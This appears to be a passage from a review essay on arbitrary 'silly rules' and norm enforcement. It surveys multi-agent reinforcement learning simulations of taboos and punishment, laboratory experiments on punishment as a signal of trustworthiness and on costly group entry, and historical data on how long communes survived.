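Köster and colleagues explain the result by a difference between enforcing rules and obeying them. To punish an offender, an agent has to notice the mark, approach and aim in the same way whichever taboo the offender broke, so learning to punish eaters of the harmless berry also helps it punish eaters of the poisonous one. But to obey, an agent must recognise each taboo berry before eating it, and learning to avoid one colour doesn't help it recognise another that it should avoid.

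The second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing offenders, so they learn to punish sooner. If all colours are equally common, an agent that eats at random breaks a taboo on average once every 24 berries under one rule and once every 12 under two. When punishment is quick and reliable, the other agents can more easily connect the loss of points with the berry they have just eaten, so they learn both taboos faster, including the useful one.

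If this is right, populations that punish more early in training should spend less time poisoned later. Köster and colleagues compared the amount of punishment in the first fifth of training with the time agents spent poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was −0.79 (p = 0.0004) across the 15 populations with only the important rule. It was −0.39 (p = 0.15) across the populations that also had the silly rule, which is too weak to rule out chance with so few populations. The populations with both rules all punished a lot and were seldom poisoned, so they differed less from one another, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

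Behaviour in a crowd is hard to interpret, because every agent reacts to all the others. Köster and colleagues therefore also tested agents alone. They copied each agent at 20 points during training and put each copy in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. They counted how many steps passed before the copy ate the berry or fired at the agent, up to 30. The copies did not learn during these tests.

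Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry than those trained with the important rule alone. They also avoided the harmless taboo berry, while agents trained without taboos ate the poisonous one as readily as before. Early readiness to punish was again associated with later avoidance of the poison. The correlation was −0.86 (p < 0.0001) with one taboo and −0.46 (p = 0.085) with two.

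Testing agents alone shows that the difference lies in what they have learned, not just in which other agents are around them. It does not show that early punishment causes later avoidance, because some populations may learn everything faster than others. The comparison between conditions is stronger evidence because the experimenters decided which populations got the second taboo. But the second taboo increases the incentive to learn as well as the amount of practice, because with more marked agents around, an agent spends less time looking for one and earns more reward per minute by punishing. Experimenters could separate these effects by giving agents extra practice without extra reward, for example by adding more marked agents and reducing the reward for punishing each one.

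### How the experiment makes enforcement easy

An agent that declines to punish in this simulation gives up 15 points, because the experimenters reward enforcers with more points than they lose by punishing. Second-order free-riding is therefore absent. Köster and colleagues call this reward hefty and say they have not shown that punishment would evolve. In the condition without taboos, agents always lost 20 points for firing and earned nothing from it, and they soon stopped. This suggests that agents would also stop punishing if the reward were removed.

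The payment could represent a bystander's satisfaction at seeing an offender suffer, or the right to seize an outlaw's property, as in medieval Iceland. Köster and colleagues also mention the conformist preference proposed by Henrich and Boyd and the coordinated punishment modelled by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles. They conjecture that agents would learn to punish those who failed to punish if that failure also got an agent marked. Each of these mechanisms would have to work before silly rules could provide any practice, so practice can't explain why people began to enforce rules.

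The mark makes enforcement even easier because all offenders look the same, whichever berry they ate. An enforcer doesn't need to know the rules and only has to learn to chase agents of a certain colour. In a human group, by contrast, learning to frown at a bare head teaches someone little about recognising fraud, and stopping a thief takes more courage than mocking a man for wearing feathers. The benefit of a silly rule should shrink as violations of silly and important rules become less alike. Researchers could measure how quickly it shrinks by repeating the experiment with a different mark for each taboo and some offenders who fight back.

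The "important" rule does not fit Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it and there are enough berries for everyone. An agent that understood the danger would avoid pink berries without any taboo. Theft is different, because a thief may understand it and still want to steal. The experiment therefore shows how punishment can teach agents what is good for them, but not whether the same training would make them cooperate when cheating would benefit them.

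These simulations don't involve costly signals. All agents start with the same kind of network and face the same payoffs, so there are no committed and uncommitted types for a signal to distinguish. Agents don't record who punished whom, choose partners by reputation or decide whether to stay in the group. They also don't need silly rules to estimate how many others will punish, unlike members in the 2018 model. The results are evidence that practice is a separate mechanism, and they don't depend on agents learning about each other's loyalty.

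The second taboo helps the agents only while they are learning. They all begin as novices and learn together, and no newcomers join later. Once they can punish well and avoid the poison, they gain nothing from the taboo but still forgo berries and punish offenders because of it. A human group always has new learners, so it might benefit from a silly rule for longer. But children grow up among adults who already enforce rules well, whereas the simulated agents started without any skilled enforcers. Newcomers to a human group would quickly learn from punishment what to avoid, and if nearly everyone obeyed, they would find few offenders on whom to practise punishing.

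### Rules that agents settle on for themselves

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the group decides what to punish, whereas Köster and colleagues had chosen the taboo berries in advance. Each agent has a second neural network that predicts whether the group would punish another agent. This network learns from a public record of every time one agent could have hit another with its beam, whether or not it did. An agent earns a bonus α for hitting an agent that its network predicts the group would punish, and loses β for hitting any other. In the main experiments, β was twice α.

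In one of their two games, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so agents do best if they all plant the same one. Half of them get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time and earns no reward by itself, so agents have an incentive to eat what others have planted instead. Agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted and may turn grey after eating, so the others can see who has been planting and which colour. Agents can also fire a beam at each other. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes it from the game for another 25.

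Agents with the bonus planted more of a single colour than agents without it and earned more in total, even after leaving out the bonus and subtracting the points that punished agents lost. They increasingly aimed their punishment at free-riders and at agents planting the wrong colour, but did not punish less overall. Vinitsky and colleagues found a similar improvement in their other game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

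The colour the group settles on depends on chance. If several agents happen to plant blue early on and others happen to hit those who don't, the networks learn that the group punishes other colours, and the bonus then makes this true. Some populations ended up with mostly blue fields, although no agent prefers blue. An agent that likes red best may then punish others for planting red. This resembles the false enforcement in Centola and colleagues' model, except that these agents conform because of the bonus and have no fear of looking insincere.

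The value of such a norm can be estimated if each patch is assumed to ripen at a rate proportional to its colour's share of the field, and agents eat whatever ripens. An all-red field then yields an average of 1.5 per patch, because half the agents get 2 from a berry and half get 1. An all-blue field yields 1. A field divided equally among the three colours yields about 0.44, because everything ripens a third as fast as in a single-colour field. The blue norm therefore yields a third less than the red one, but more than twice as much as having no norm.

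So the content of the norm is arbitrary, but the norm is not a silly rule, because everyone benefits when another agent plants the common colour, whichever colour that is. Vinitsky and colleagues show that learning agents can produce norms nobody would have chosen, and that such norms can still raise welfare by getting everyone to do the same thing. They don't show that agents would add a further rule with no benefit of its own, or that they would gain by having one. They also warn that maintaining norms may not be worth the effort, and that in some games the same agents might settle only on harmful or unfair norms.

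They had to stop the predicting networks from learning after 50 million steps. When the networks in the pollution game kept learning, the group's rewards rose quickly and then fell again. One possible reason is that agents were still hitting cooperative agents by mistake, and the networks learned to approve of this. Another is that networks forget how to classify an offence once nobody commits it any more. In that case, deterrence would undermine itself, because members who never see a violation would lose the ability to recognise one.

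Practice at enforcing silly rules would not keep agents from forgetting an important one, because by Köster and colleagues' account only the skill of punishing carries over from one rule to another. Seeing someone punished for a dress-code violation would not preserve a network's ability to recognize theft. If forgetting is the problem, the group needs some reminder of the important rule itself.

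*Altared Environments*, by Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, uses much the same planting game but fixes the approved colour in advance and rewards punishers, as Köster and colleagues did. An agent gains 10 points for hitting anyone who is not red and loses 10 for hitting anyone who is. In one condition, the middle of the map contains an "altar", a patch that displays the approved colour. Agents that step on it keep the image in memory, but they still have to learn what it means.

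Red came to cover more than 95 per cent of the field with or without the altar. Agents with the altar earned more, excluding payments for punishing, and fewer of them free-rode or planted other colours. They also kept punishing free-riders late in training, when agents with a hidden rule had largely stopped punishing anyone. A public statement of the rule thus supported enforcement without any silly rule. Trivedi and colleagues did not test whether adding one would help further. They see the altar as a step towards normative competence, the ability to infer from interaction which behaviour a community sanctions and to adjust to it.

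### Arbitrary rules without punishment

Useless rules can also appear in a group that never punishes anyone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, gave agents a list of 68 possible rules, such as "don't take apples from someone else's land" or "don't move while facing east". Each agent assumes that the others share some set of rules and know exactly what they are. It watches what they do, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible rule:

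new odds = old odds × (probability of the action if the rule exists ÷ probability if it doesn't).

When an agent walks around a neighbour's apple tree even though the shortest path to food leads through it, other agents have evidence of a rule against taking the neighbour's apples. Agents start by giving each possible rule a 5 per cent probability (odds of 1 to 19), and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count a rule as learned when that probability reaches 95 per cent (19 to 1). The odds must therefore rise by a factor of 361, which takes nine observations if each is twice as likely with the rule as without it. This explains why a newcomer placed among three experienced agents learned most of their rules within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn from rewards alone may need millions.

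Newcomers also learned rules that didn't exist. When the experienced agents followed five rules, newcomers found 83 per cent of them on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules they believed in were real. When the experienced agents followed one rule, only 6 per cent of the rules newcomers believed in were real. Some of the false rules restated a real one with a different number. Others came from coincidence. The experienced agents kept the river clean, so nobody ever moved about while it was more than 55 per cent polluted, and newcomers concluded that moving then was forbidden.

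Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then put three learning agents together with no experienced ones to copy. Every 15 steps, each agent randomly drew a set of rules to follow, including each possible rule with the probability it currently gave that rule. These probabilities started at 5 per cent, so each agent began with between three and four rules on average. Each agent also assumed that the others knew the rules. If one agent stood still whenever it faced east, the other two took this as evidence of a rule and became more likely to do the same, which the first agent then took as confirmation.

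The agents converged on shared rules, many of them silly. A rule against moving while facing east emerged in 6 of the 13 runs, and one against moving when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted in 8. (The published table gives these as 0.46 and 0.61 per cent, but the figures only make sense as shares of the 13 runs.) Some useful rules emerged too. In 8 runs, for example, agents with one of the three roles were expected to clean the river once it was more than 30 per cent polluted.

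Nobody has to enforce these rules because the agents want to obey any rule they believe in. Breaking a prohibition counts as a loss of 1, the value of an apple. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think this built-in motive is probably why useless rules persist, and they expect more beneficial rules to emerge among agents that consider whether obeying is worthwhile.

The researchers measured welfare only for rules they had chosen themselves, not for the rules that emerged. Fewer fields dried out and agents earned more when the experienced agents followed the five chosen rules than when they followed none. One rule that emerged, standing still when facing east, presumably reduces the number of apples an agent collects. Another, about the polluted river, does no harm while the river stays clean, but if pollution got bad enough for the rule to apply, agents away from the bank could not go and clean it up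 without breaking the rule.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that silly rules which arise in this way might later stabilise a group in the way Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose. That would require agents to punish, which theirs don't. Their experiment is better evidence for the view that silly rules are a by-product of learning from others. If people assume that their neighbours have reasons for what they do, they will infer rules from habits and accidents, whether or not those rules help the group.

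The same research suggests which rules are likely to last. When novices replaced agents that died, a prohibition on overpicking apples survived even with lifespans of 50 steps, because everyone followed it all the time in full view. Duties that applied to only one role, such as paying the cleaner, tended to die out even with lifespans of 600 steps, because a novice could learn them only from the one other agent with the same role. A food taboo that binds everyone should therefore be easier to pass on than an elaborate duty for a few specialists, even if the duty is more useful.

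### When punishing really costs something

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, come closer to addressing the problem that Köster and colleagues set aside. In their simulations, punishing reduces the punisher's own payoff, and agents may punish cooperators as well as defectors. In some populations, agents can also choose partners by reputation. In those populations, punishment could act as a costly signal, as in Gintis and colleagues' model, by earning punishers a reputation that attracts better partners.

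Dasgupta and Musolesi found that third-party punishment produced more cooperation than punishment by the victim, and that combining the two produced the most cooperation, and did so fastest. But populations in which only victims punished earned significantly more, so the extra enforcement evidently reduced earnings by more than the extra cooperation raised them. Punishment by victims worked better when combined with reputation and partner selection, which fits the idea that punishers need some personal benefit. However, the agents faced only ordinary cooperation and defection, so the results can't show whether enforcing a silly rule would earn an agent a good reputation.

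Work from 2026 has not filled this gap. *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), a study of punishment in public-goods games on a grid, notes that most studies combining punishment with deep reinforcement learning still define the punishment rules from outside. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) offers a theory of how norms can emerge when agents coordinate by a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, but it does not address whether useless rules train agents to enforce norms. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), none of 30 groups of language-model agents that deliberated about their rules proposed that members punish one another at their own expense.

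*NormGym* (2026) tests whether an agent new to an established community can learn its hidden norm through interaction. The norm is one of 50, all deliberately arbitrary, which govern such things as where agents may go and how they share resources. Köster and colleagues' agents had the narrower task of avoiding one or two colours of berry. But *NormGym* also uses norms written in advance, so it doesn't show how arbitrary rules arise.

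A small change to the berry experiment would test practice and signalling together. If the 35-point reward were removed, agents would lose 20 points each time they punished. The experimenters could also let agents remember who had punished and choose partners accordingly, and keep some agents in the group much longer than others. Punishing would then distinguish long-term members from those who soon leave if a good reputation were worth more than 20 points to the first group and less than 20 to the second. Adding a harmless taboo for some populations would show whether it gave agents more chances to earn that reputation or only more ways to lose points.

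## Laboratory experiments with people

The learning agents in the berry simulations could gain nothing from a reputation for punishing, but people might gain others' trust. Researchers have tested this in games played for small sums of real money.

### Whether punishers deserve more trust

Someone who punishes a stranger's selfishness at a cost to themselves may be showing that they are not selfish. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, modelled this idea and then tested it. In the model, a Signaller can punish selfish behaviour, and a Chooser sees whether they do before deciding whether to take them as a partner. Trustworthy Signallers do best by cooperating with a partner who trusts them, while exploitative ones do best by cheating. The cost of punishing varies, and Signallers punish only when it is less than a partnership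 is worth.

The signal is informative if trustworthy people more often face the low cost of punishing. Jordan and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, whatever makes honesty worthwhile for someone, such as grateful neighbours or a leader who rewards good conduct, also rewards that person for deterring harm to others. Second, trustworthy people attract more partners, who can protect them if someone they punish retaliates.

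Suppose trustworthy and exploitative people are equally common, and the Chooser loses twice as much with an exploitative partner as they gain with a trustworthy one. The Chooser should then accept only people who are more than twice as likely to be trustworthy as exploitative. If punishing is a small sacrifice for 40 per cent of trustworthy people and 10 per cent of exploitative ones, a punisher is four times as likely to be trustworthy as exploitative, so the Chooser should accept punishers.

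Now suppose everyone can also help a stranger, and helping is cheap for 80 per cent of trustworthy people and 10 per cent of exploitative ones. If the two costs are independent, the odds for someone who punishes but doesn't help are

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.9.

The Chooser should reject this person. Someone who helps but doesn't punish has odds of about 5.3 and is a good choice. When people also have the chance to help, punishing becomes useless as a signal, because failing to help is such strong evidence against them.

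Jordan and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first stage, a Helper decided whether to share money with a Recipient, and an unaffected Punisher could pay to punish a selfish Helper. Signallers played as the Punisher, as the Helper, or once as each with different people. The second stage was a trust game. The Chooser sent some money to the Signaller, the experimenters tripled it, and the Signaller decided how much to send back. Choosers could base the amount they sent on what the Signaller had done in the first stage, and Signallers knew this in advance.

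| | Could only punish | Could punish and help | Could only help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaller–Chooser pairs | 397 | 393 | 409 |
| Signallers who punished | 41% | 30% | – |
| Extra money sent to punishers | 16 points | 4 points | – |
| Extra money punishers returned | 8 points | −0.3 points | – |
| Signallers who helped | – | 82% | 81% |
| Extra money sent to helpers | – | 37 points | 39 points |
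| Extra money helpers returned | – | 22 points | 25 points |

The points are percentage points, and each compares people who punished or helped with people who could have but didn't. When punishing was the only possible signal, Choosers trusted punishers more and were right to. For each dollar a Chooser sent, the Signaller received three, and punishers returned about 24 cents more than non-punishers did. When Signallers could also help, fewer of them punished, and those who did were no more trustworthy than those who didn't, though Choosers still mistakenly trusted them slightly more.

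Jordan and colleagues tested whether Choosers sent punishers more money because they expected punishers to retaliate if treated badly. They replaced the trust game with an ultimatum game, in which the Signaller can reject a low offer at a cost. Choosers then offered punishers only 3 points more than non-punishers, compared with 16 points more in a repeat of the trust game. Choosers evidently took punishment more as a sign of fairness than of readiness to retaliate.

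A group member worried about theft needs to know whether a bystander would step in. The trust game measures whether the punisher would cheat the Chooser, and the ultimatum game measures whether punishers defend their own interests. Neither gives the punisher a second chance to punish on someone else's behalf. The violation in the experiment was also a selfish refusal to share, so the results provide no direct evidence about people who enforce silly rules.

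Jordan and colleagues relied on habits that people bring from daily life and did not vary what punishing or honesty was worth to different participants. Their results therefore fit the model but do not show that a difference in costs makes punishers trustworthy.

### A second experiment with a different answer

Przepiorka and Liebe (2016), in *Generosity is a sign of trustworthiness*, tested a similar question in a laboratory and got a different answer. One player divided some money, and either the player who received the smaller share or a third party could punish a selfish division. Participants then played a trust game. Punishers were no more trustworthy than non-punishers, and participants did not trust them more. They placed less trust in victims who had punished than in victims who had not. Players who had divided the money generously were trusted more and were more trustworthy.

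The two experiments agree about generosity but disagree about punishment. Jordan and colleagues explain earlier disagreements by differences in what observers knew. In one experiment, punishing greatly increased observers' trust when they knew nothing about how helpful the punisher was. In another, punishing had little effect when observers did know. The same explanation may apply to Przepiorka and Liebe's result, since they also studied generosity and punishment together, but it applies fully only if participants knew that the punisher had passed up a chance to be generous.

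Sample size may matter too. Jordan and colleagues found the 8-point difference in trustworthiness among 397 pairs (p = 0.001). With 100 pairs, an experiment would detect a difference of that size less than half the time, so a small experiment that finds no difference is weak evidence that none exists. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the distrust of victims who punished. People may have seen them as vengeful.

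Kupfer and Tybur note that people often don't reward third-party punishers, and suggest that this is because observers can't tell what motivated the punishment. In three experiments with 1,711 participants, third parties could express anger or disgust at an offence, either instead of imposing a fine or in addition to it. Participants trusted those who expressed these emotions more than those who didn't, and more than those who punished financially. Expressing disgust costs nothing in such a game, so observers must care about more than the cost of a response.

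*Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* (Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman, 2021) reports 24 studies with more than 21,000 participants. Observers generally saw people who compensated victims as better partners than people who punished offenders, even when the observers favoured punishment themselves. Compensating was also an honest signal of lower "Dark Triad" traits, which are narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. If members of a group compete for trust, they may choose to compensate victims rather than punish offenders, which is a problem if the group needs deterrence.

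Silly rules may be different here, because breaking one leaves no victim to compensate. A bystander who sees a man with bright feathers on his arrows can only respond to him or do nothing. By Jordan and colleagues' reasoning, punishing him should therefore be more informative than punishing a thief. No experiment has tested this prediction, and it would hold only if observers didn't already know how helpful the bystander was on other occasions.

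### Paying to join a more cooperative group

In Iannaccone's theory, pointless burdens keep free-riders out of religious groups. This is hard to test in real congregations, where members may accept the burdens because they believe in them. *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) removed belief and identity from the test by making the burden a rule of a public-goods game.

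Each player in a group of four received ten tokens. A token placed in the group account paid 0.4 to every member, or 1.6 in total. In the ordinary game, a kept token was worth 1. In the sacrifice game, players first chose how much a kept token should be worth, from 0.95 down to 0.55. The experimenters grouped players who made similar choices and set the value of a kept token to the group's average choice. Nobody received the lost value. Keeping every token still earned each player the most, because even 0.55 is more than 0.4.

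An October 2010 version of the study reports results from 120 students at George Mason University in Virginia. In the first sacrifice game, 51 students asked for a value below 0.95. Students who played the ordinary game first contributed 3.75 tokens on average in groups with a sacrifice and 1.34 in groups without one. Those who played the sacrifice game first contributed 4.89 and 2.50, respectively. Free-riders, who planned to give nothing no matter how much others gave, chose a sacrifice only about one time in six.

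In a later summary, *Cooperation through unproductive costs*, the researchers report that more than half of the cooperators chose a costly group. Contributions averaged around 85 per cent of players' tokens in the most costly groups, 35 per cent in moderately costly ones and 15 per cent in the least costly. These percentages allow a rough calculation of earnings, if a kept token was worth 0.75 in a moderately costly group:

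| Value of a kept token | Share contributed | Average member earns | Free-rider in the same group earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 15% | 10.5 | 11.3 |
| 0.75 | 35% | 10.5 | 11.7 |
| 0.55 | 85% | 14.4 | 15.7 |

Members give up as much as they gain from a moderate sacrifice, and only the largest sacrifice makes them clearly better off. The largest sacrifice is also risky because, if nobody contributes, members of that group end with 5.5 each, compared with 9.5 in the group with the smallest sacrifice. In the 2010 version, average earnings rose only slightly with the size of the sacrifice.

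The last column shows a weakness in the screen. A free-rider who knew how the groups would behave would earn 15.7 by joining the most costly group and 11.3 by staying in the least costly. The sacrifice was too small to deter such a person. It worked because players had to choose before they knew what others would give. Aimone and colleagues expected some free-riders to enter costly groups and called them infiltrators. Each student played only two sacrifice games, too few to show whether infiltrators would become more common as people learned.

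Contributing was also cheaper in the costly groups. Moving a token to the group account costs its owner 0.55 when a kept token is worth 0.95, but only 0.15 when a kept token is worth 0.55. Some people probably gave more for this reason, not because they were already more cooperative. The researchers identified free-riders partly from their plans in the sacrifice game, so the lower cost may also have made the sorting look more effective than it was.

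In *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022) avoided both problems by measuring cooperativeness before students chose a group and charging a flat fee that left the cost of contributing unchanged. They classified 171 of the 372 Czech students as cooperators, 94 as selfish and 107 as tempted, meaning willing to cooperate until free-riding became profitable enough.

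Each student then chose between two groups for a five-round game, with 40 crowns per round. Both groups asked members to contribute as much as possible. One also took a fee from each member before every round and destroyed it, to demonstrate the members' intentions. Lang and colleagues randomly offered students a fee of either 6 crowns or 1 crown. With the higher fee, 57 per cent of cooperators and 32 per cent of selfish students chose the group that charged it. With the lower fee, 67 per cent of cooperators and 61 per cent of selfish students did. The higher fee kept out more selfish students, but it also put off many cooperators.

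In the end, 284 students played. Their average earnings and contributions, worked out from the published estimates, were roughly as follows:

| Group | Share of remaining money contributed | Earnings over five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 6-crown fee | 68% | 286 crowns |
| No fee, when the alternative cost 6 | 44% | 287 crowns |
| 1-crown fee | 61% | 313 crowns |
| No fee, when the alternative cost 1 | 42% | 284 crowns |

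Members who paid 6 crowns cooperated the most, but the fee used up everything they gained from cooperating. Members who paid 1 crown earned the most, contrary to what Lang and colleagues had predicted.

Screening explains little of that success. If the three types were equally common in both versions of the experiment, selfish students made up about 23 per cent of those who chose the 1-crown fee and 29 per cent of those who avoided it. That difference is small compared with the large difference in contributions. Perhaps choosing a group whose members "demonstrate their intentions" felt like making a promise, or gave people a reason to expect cooperation from others. The instructions explained what the fee meant, so it isn't clear that an unexplained fee would have had the same effect.

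Most silly rules are closer to the 1-crown fee than to the 6-crown one. Lang and colleagues suggest that a heavy one-time cost, such as an initiation, might be worthwhile, while small regular costs might be enough for everyday cooperation. The two experiments show that pointless costs can attract contributors, but they don't show whether such costs attract enforcers, because players could not punish anyone.

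### Criticising others in order to look sincere

Centola and colleagues assumed in their model that people who follow a rule only under pressure will punish others to hide that they don't support it. Two of the same researchers tested this with people in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009). In the first experiment, participants at a wine tasting chose whether to agree with a group verdict that they had good reason to doubt, then judged one another's performance. Those who had given in publicly criticised the one person who hadn't. The second experiment found the same behaviour when participants evaluated an academic text. In a third, observers took enforcement as a sign that the enforcer really supported the norm.

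The wine tasting comes closest of the experiments here to testing a silly rule, since nobody gains materially when another taster praises the right glass. It shows that people will enforce such a rule without believing in it. One likely reason is that they overestimate how easily others can tell they are insincere. Willer and colleagues add that criticising a dissenter hides insincerity only if the criticism looks voluntary. For example, when an honour code obliges students to report cheating, a report is poor evidence of what the student believes.

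False enforcement can make enforcement very weak evidence of belief. Suppose that 20 of 100 tasters sincerely accept the verdict. Half of them criticise the dissenter, as do 40 per cent of the 80 doubters, so only ten of the 42 critics are sincere. An observer who hears someone criticise the dissenter should raise their estimate that the critic is sincere only from 20 per cent to 24 per cent. If doubters were more likely to criticise than believers, the estimate should fall. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan write in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that Willer and colleagues' argument implies such a mismatch, with enforcers looking more sincere than bystanders but being more likely to have broken the norm in private.

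Criticising a lone dissenter is also safe, because the rest of the group has already sided against them. The experiments show that people enforce silly rules when it is safe and an audience will think well of them. The experiments provide little evidence about whether people would confront a thief.

Jordan and colleagues' Signallers also had an audience, but when they had no chance to help, those who punished really were more trustworthy. Unlike the wine tasters, they had to pay to punish, and most of them probably believed in the norm they were enforcing, that selfishness is wrong. Either difference could explain why their punishment was a more honest signal than the tasters' criticism. An experiment that charged tasters for criticising the dissenter could show which difference matters.

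### What people learn by watching others punish

Silly rules are informative only if observers generalise from one kind of violation to another. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, looked for a related kind of generalisation in 314 people from Quebec. Participants read 17 short descriptions of everyday violations, such as a parent swearing at a daycare centre. For each, they rated how inappropriate it was and chose whether to do nothing, gossip about the person, avoid them or make a derogatory remark.

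They then read 22 new descriptions. For each one, they guessed how an anonymous earlier participant had reacted, then saw the real answer. The researchers had picked the answers so that 15 of the 22 showed the same punishment, which was gossip for some participants, avoidance for others and confrontation for the rest. Finally, participants went through the original 17 descriptions again.

At first, participants chose to do nothing in 73 per cent of cases. Among those who then watched a group that mostly gossiped, a typical participant's estimated chance of gossiping about an average violation rose from 2.6 to 6.0 per cent. It rose by about 1 percentage point among those who watched the other groups. The chance of avoiding the offender rose from 1.2 to 2.7 per cent after people watched a group that did so, and the chance of confronting the offender rose from 1.0 to 1.6 per cent after they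 watched confrontation. Each of these two increases was significantly larger than the increase in one comparison group but not the other.

So people applied what they had seen to violations they hadn't seen anyone punish. The changes were small, though, and the choices were hypothetical. The sample was also narrow: 293 of the 314 participants were women, and almost all were white. Every participant watched people who punished far more than the participant did, so we can't tell how much of the general rise in punishment came from watching and how much from answering the same questions twice. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between kinds of punishment.

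This is evidence that people copy a style of enforcement, which could help newcomers learn how a group punishes. It is weaker evidence that people learn to predict enforcement, because Désilets and colleagues analysed what participants said they would do themselves, and a member deciding whether to stay needs to forecast what others will do. The guesses in the middle part of the experiment would be more useful for studying prediction. If participants increasingly guessed "gossip" for new violations, they were learning what to expect from the group.

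The ratings are also relevant to the 2018 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the same share of people enforce silly and important rules. In Quebec, the more inappropriate participants found a violation, the less often they chose to do nothing, with a rank correlation of −0.94 across the 39 descriptions. Observers who saw only minor violations and assumed people react to all violations alike would therefore underestimate how many would respond to a worse one.

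Observers must also be able to tell what someone is being punished for. Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013), in *Punish and Voice*, had groups of four play a public-goods game for 30 rounds, with twelve groups in each of three versions. In rounds 11 to 20, members could fine one another, send one another a message stating how much people should contribute and why, or do both. Sending a message was free. The average contributions, out of a possible 20, were:

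| Version | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Fines only | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Fines and messages | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

Groups with both fines and messages did best, and they used about an eighth as much punishment as groups with fines alone. Part of their lead over the fines-only groups was there from the start, but that doesn't so easily explain the last column, which shows contributions after the experimenters removed both fines and messages. Contributions stayed slightly above their original level in the groups that had had both, and fell well below it in the others. Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that people who receive only a fine have to work out the rule by trial and error.

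Unlike members in the 2018 model, a real newcomer who sees a man being shunned may not know whether it is because of his arrows or an old debt. Silly rules can help such a newcomer only if people also say what they are objecting to. This takes little effort, since people who enforce dress codes through mockery usually mention the clothes.

### Whether enforcers of trivial rules also enforce serious ones

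None of these experiments compared how the same person responded to a breach of a silly rule and to a serious wrong. Jordan and colleagues observed people punish selfishness once, and Willer and colleagues observed people criticise a harmless opinion. Désilets and colleagues showed participants answers that each came from a different stranger, so nobody could learn whether a person who objects to one thing also objects to another.

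Two probabilities would settle how much silly rules can reveal. Let q₁ be the chance that someone who enforces silly rules will also enforce an important one, and q₀ the same chance for someone who lets silly breaches pass. If a share s of the group enforces silly rules, the share who will protect a victim is

s·q₁ + (1 − s)·q₀.

The 2018 model assumes that everyone who enforces silly rules will protect a victim (q₁ = 1) and that no one else will (q₀ = 0), so the share of members who enforce silly rules equals the share who will protect a victim. Suppose instead that q₁ is 0.7 and q₀ is 0.45. When 60 per cent of members enforce silly rules, 60 per cent will protect a victim, just as in the model. But if the share enforcing silly rules drops to 40 per cent, the share who will protect a victim drops only to 55 per cent. Members who reasoned as they do in the model would leave a group that was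 still worth staying in. In general, the change in the share who will protect a victim is the change in the share enforcing silly rules multiplied by q₁ − q₀. If the two probabilities are equal, watching people enforce silly rules reveals nothing about who will help.

The public data from Quebec could give a first estimate. Each participant reacted to 17 violations of differing seriousness, so researchers could check whether those who objected to the mildest were also more likely to object to the worst. However, the participants were only responding to imaginary situations, and swearing at a daycare centre is very different from theft.

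A better test would adapt Jordan and colleagues' design. In the first stage, a group could adopt an arbitrary rule, such as using blue counters when red ones work equally well, and a bystander could pay to fine anyone who used red. In the second stage, one player would steal from another, and the same bystander could pay to fine the thief. Comparing the bystander's two decisions would give q₁ and q₀. A Chooser who had seen only the first stage could then decide whether to leave money where the thief might take it. That choice would show whether people draw the inference.

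Small changes to this design could separate the explanations. If some bystanders made their first decision in private, the difference between their decisions and those of the other bystanders would measure how much enforcement is for show. Charging bystanders more to impose a fine would test the costly-signal explanation, which predicts that expensive fines are better evidence about the people who impose them. Keeping the fine cheap and adding rounds with coloured counters would test the extra-observation explanation. It predicts that Choosers will judge the bystanders more accurately the more often they have watched them.

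## Evidence from communes, congregations and public places

The stakes can be higher in communes than in the laboratory, where players gave up a little money over a few rounds. Some communes have asked members to give up alcohol, private property or marriage, and a commune whose members shirk may not survive the winter. Historical records show what many communes demanded and how long they lasted.

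### Communes that demanded more

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested the theory that religious rituals and taboos are costly signals that promote cooperation. They counted the constraints and ritual requirements that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on members, and compared these counts with how long each commune survived. Communes suit this test because they all depend on shared labour, which gives members a temptation to let others do the work.

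Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but secular communes with more requirements did not. The number of requirements is a crude measure of cost, since a ban on tobacco counts as much as a ban on marriage, but this limitation applies to both kinds of commune.

If the burden alone produced cooperation, secular communes should have benefited too, because giving up meat is as hard for a socialist as for a believer. The separating condition may explain why they did not. The ritual with a burden of 5 worked because committed members expected trust worth 8. If committed members of a secular commune expect only 4, the same ritual drives everyone away. Religious belief would matter because it raises what committed members expect to gain, by promising salvation as well as help with the harvest.

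This rescues the theory, but it makes belief as important as cost, and nobody can measure what members of a vanished commune expected. It also predicts that secular communes whose members expected little should have failed sooner if they made heavy demands, which is a stronger prediction than no relationship.

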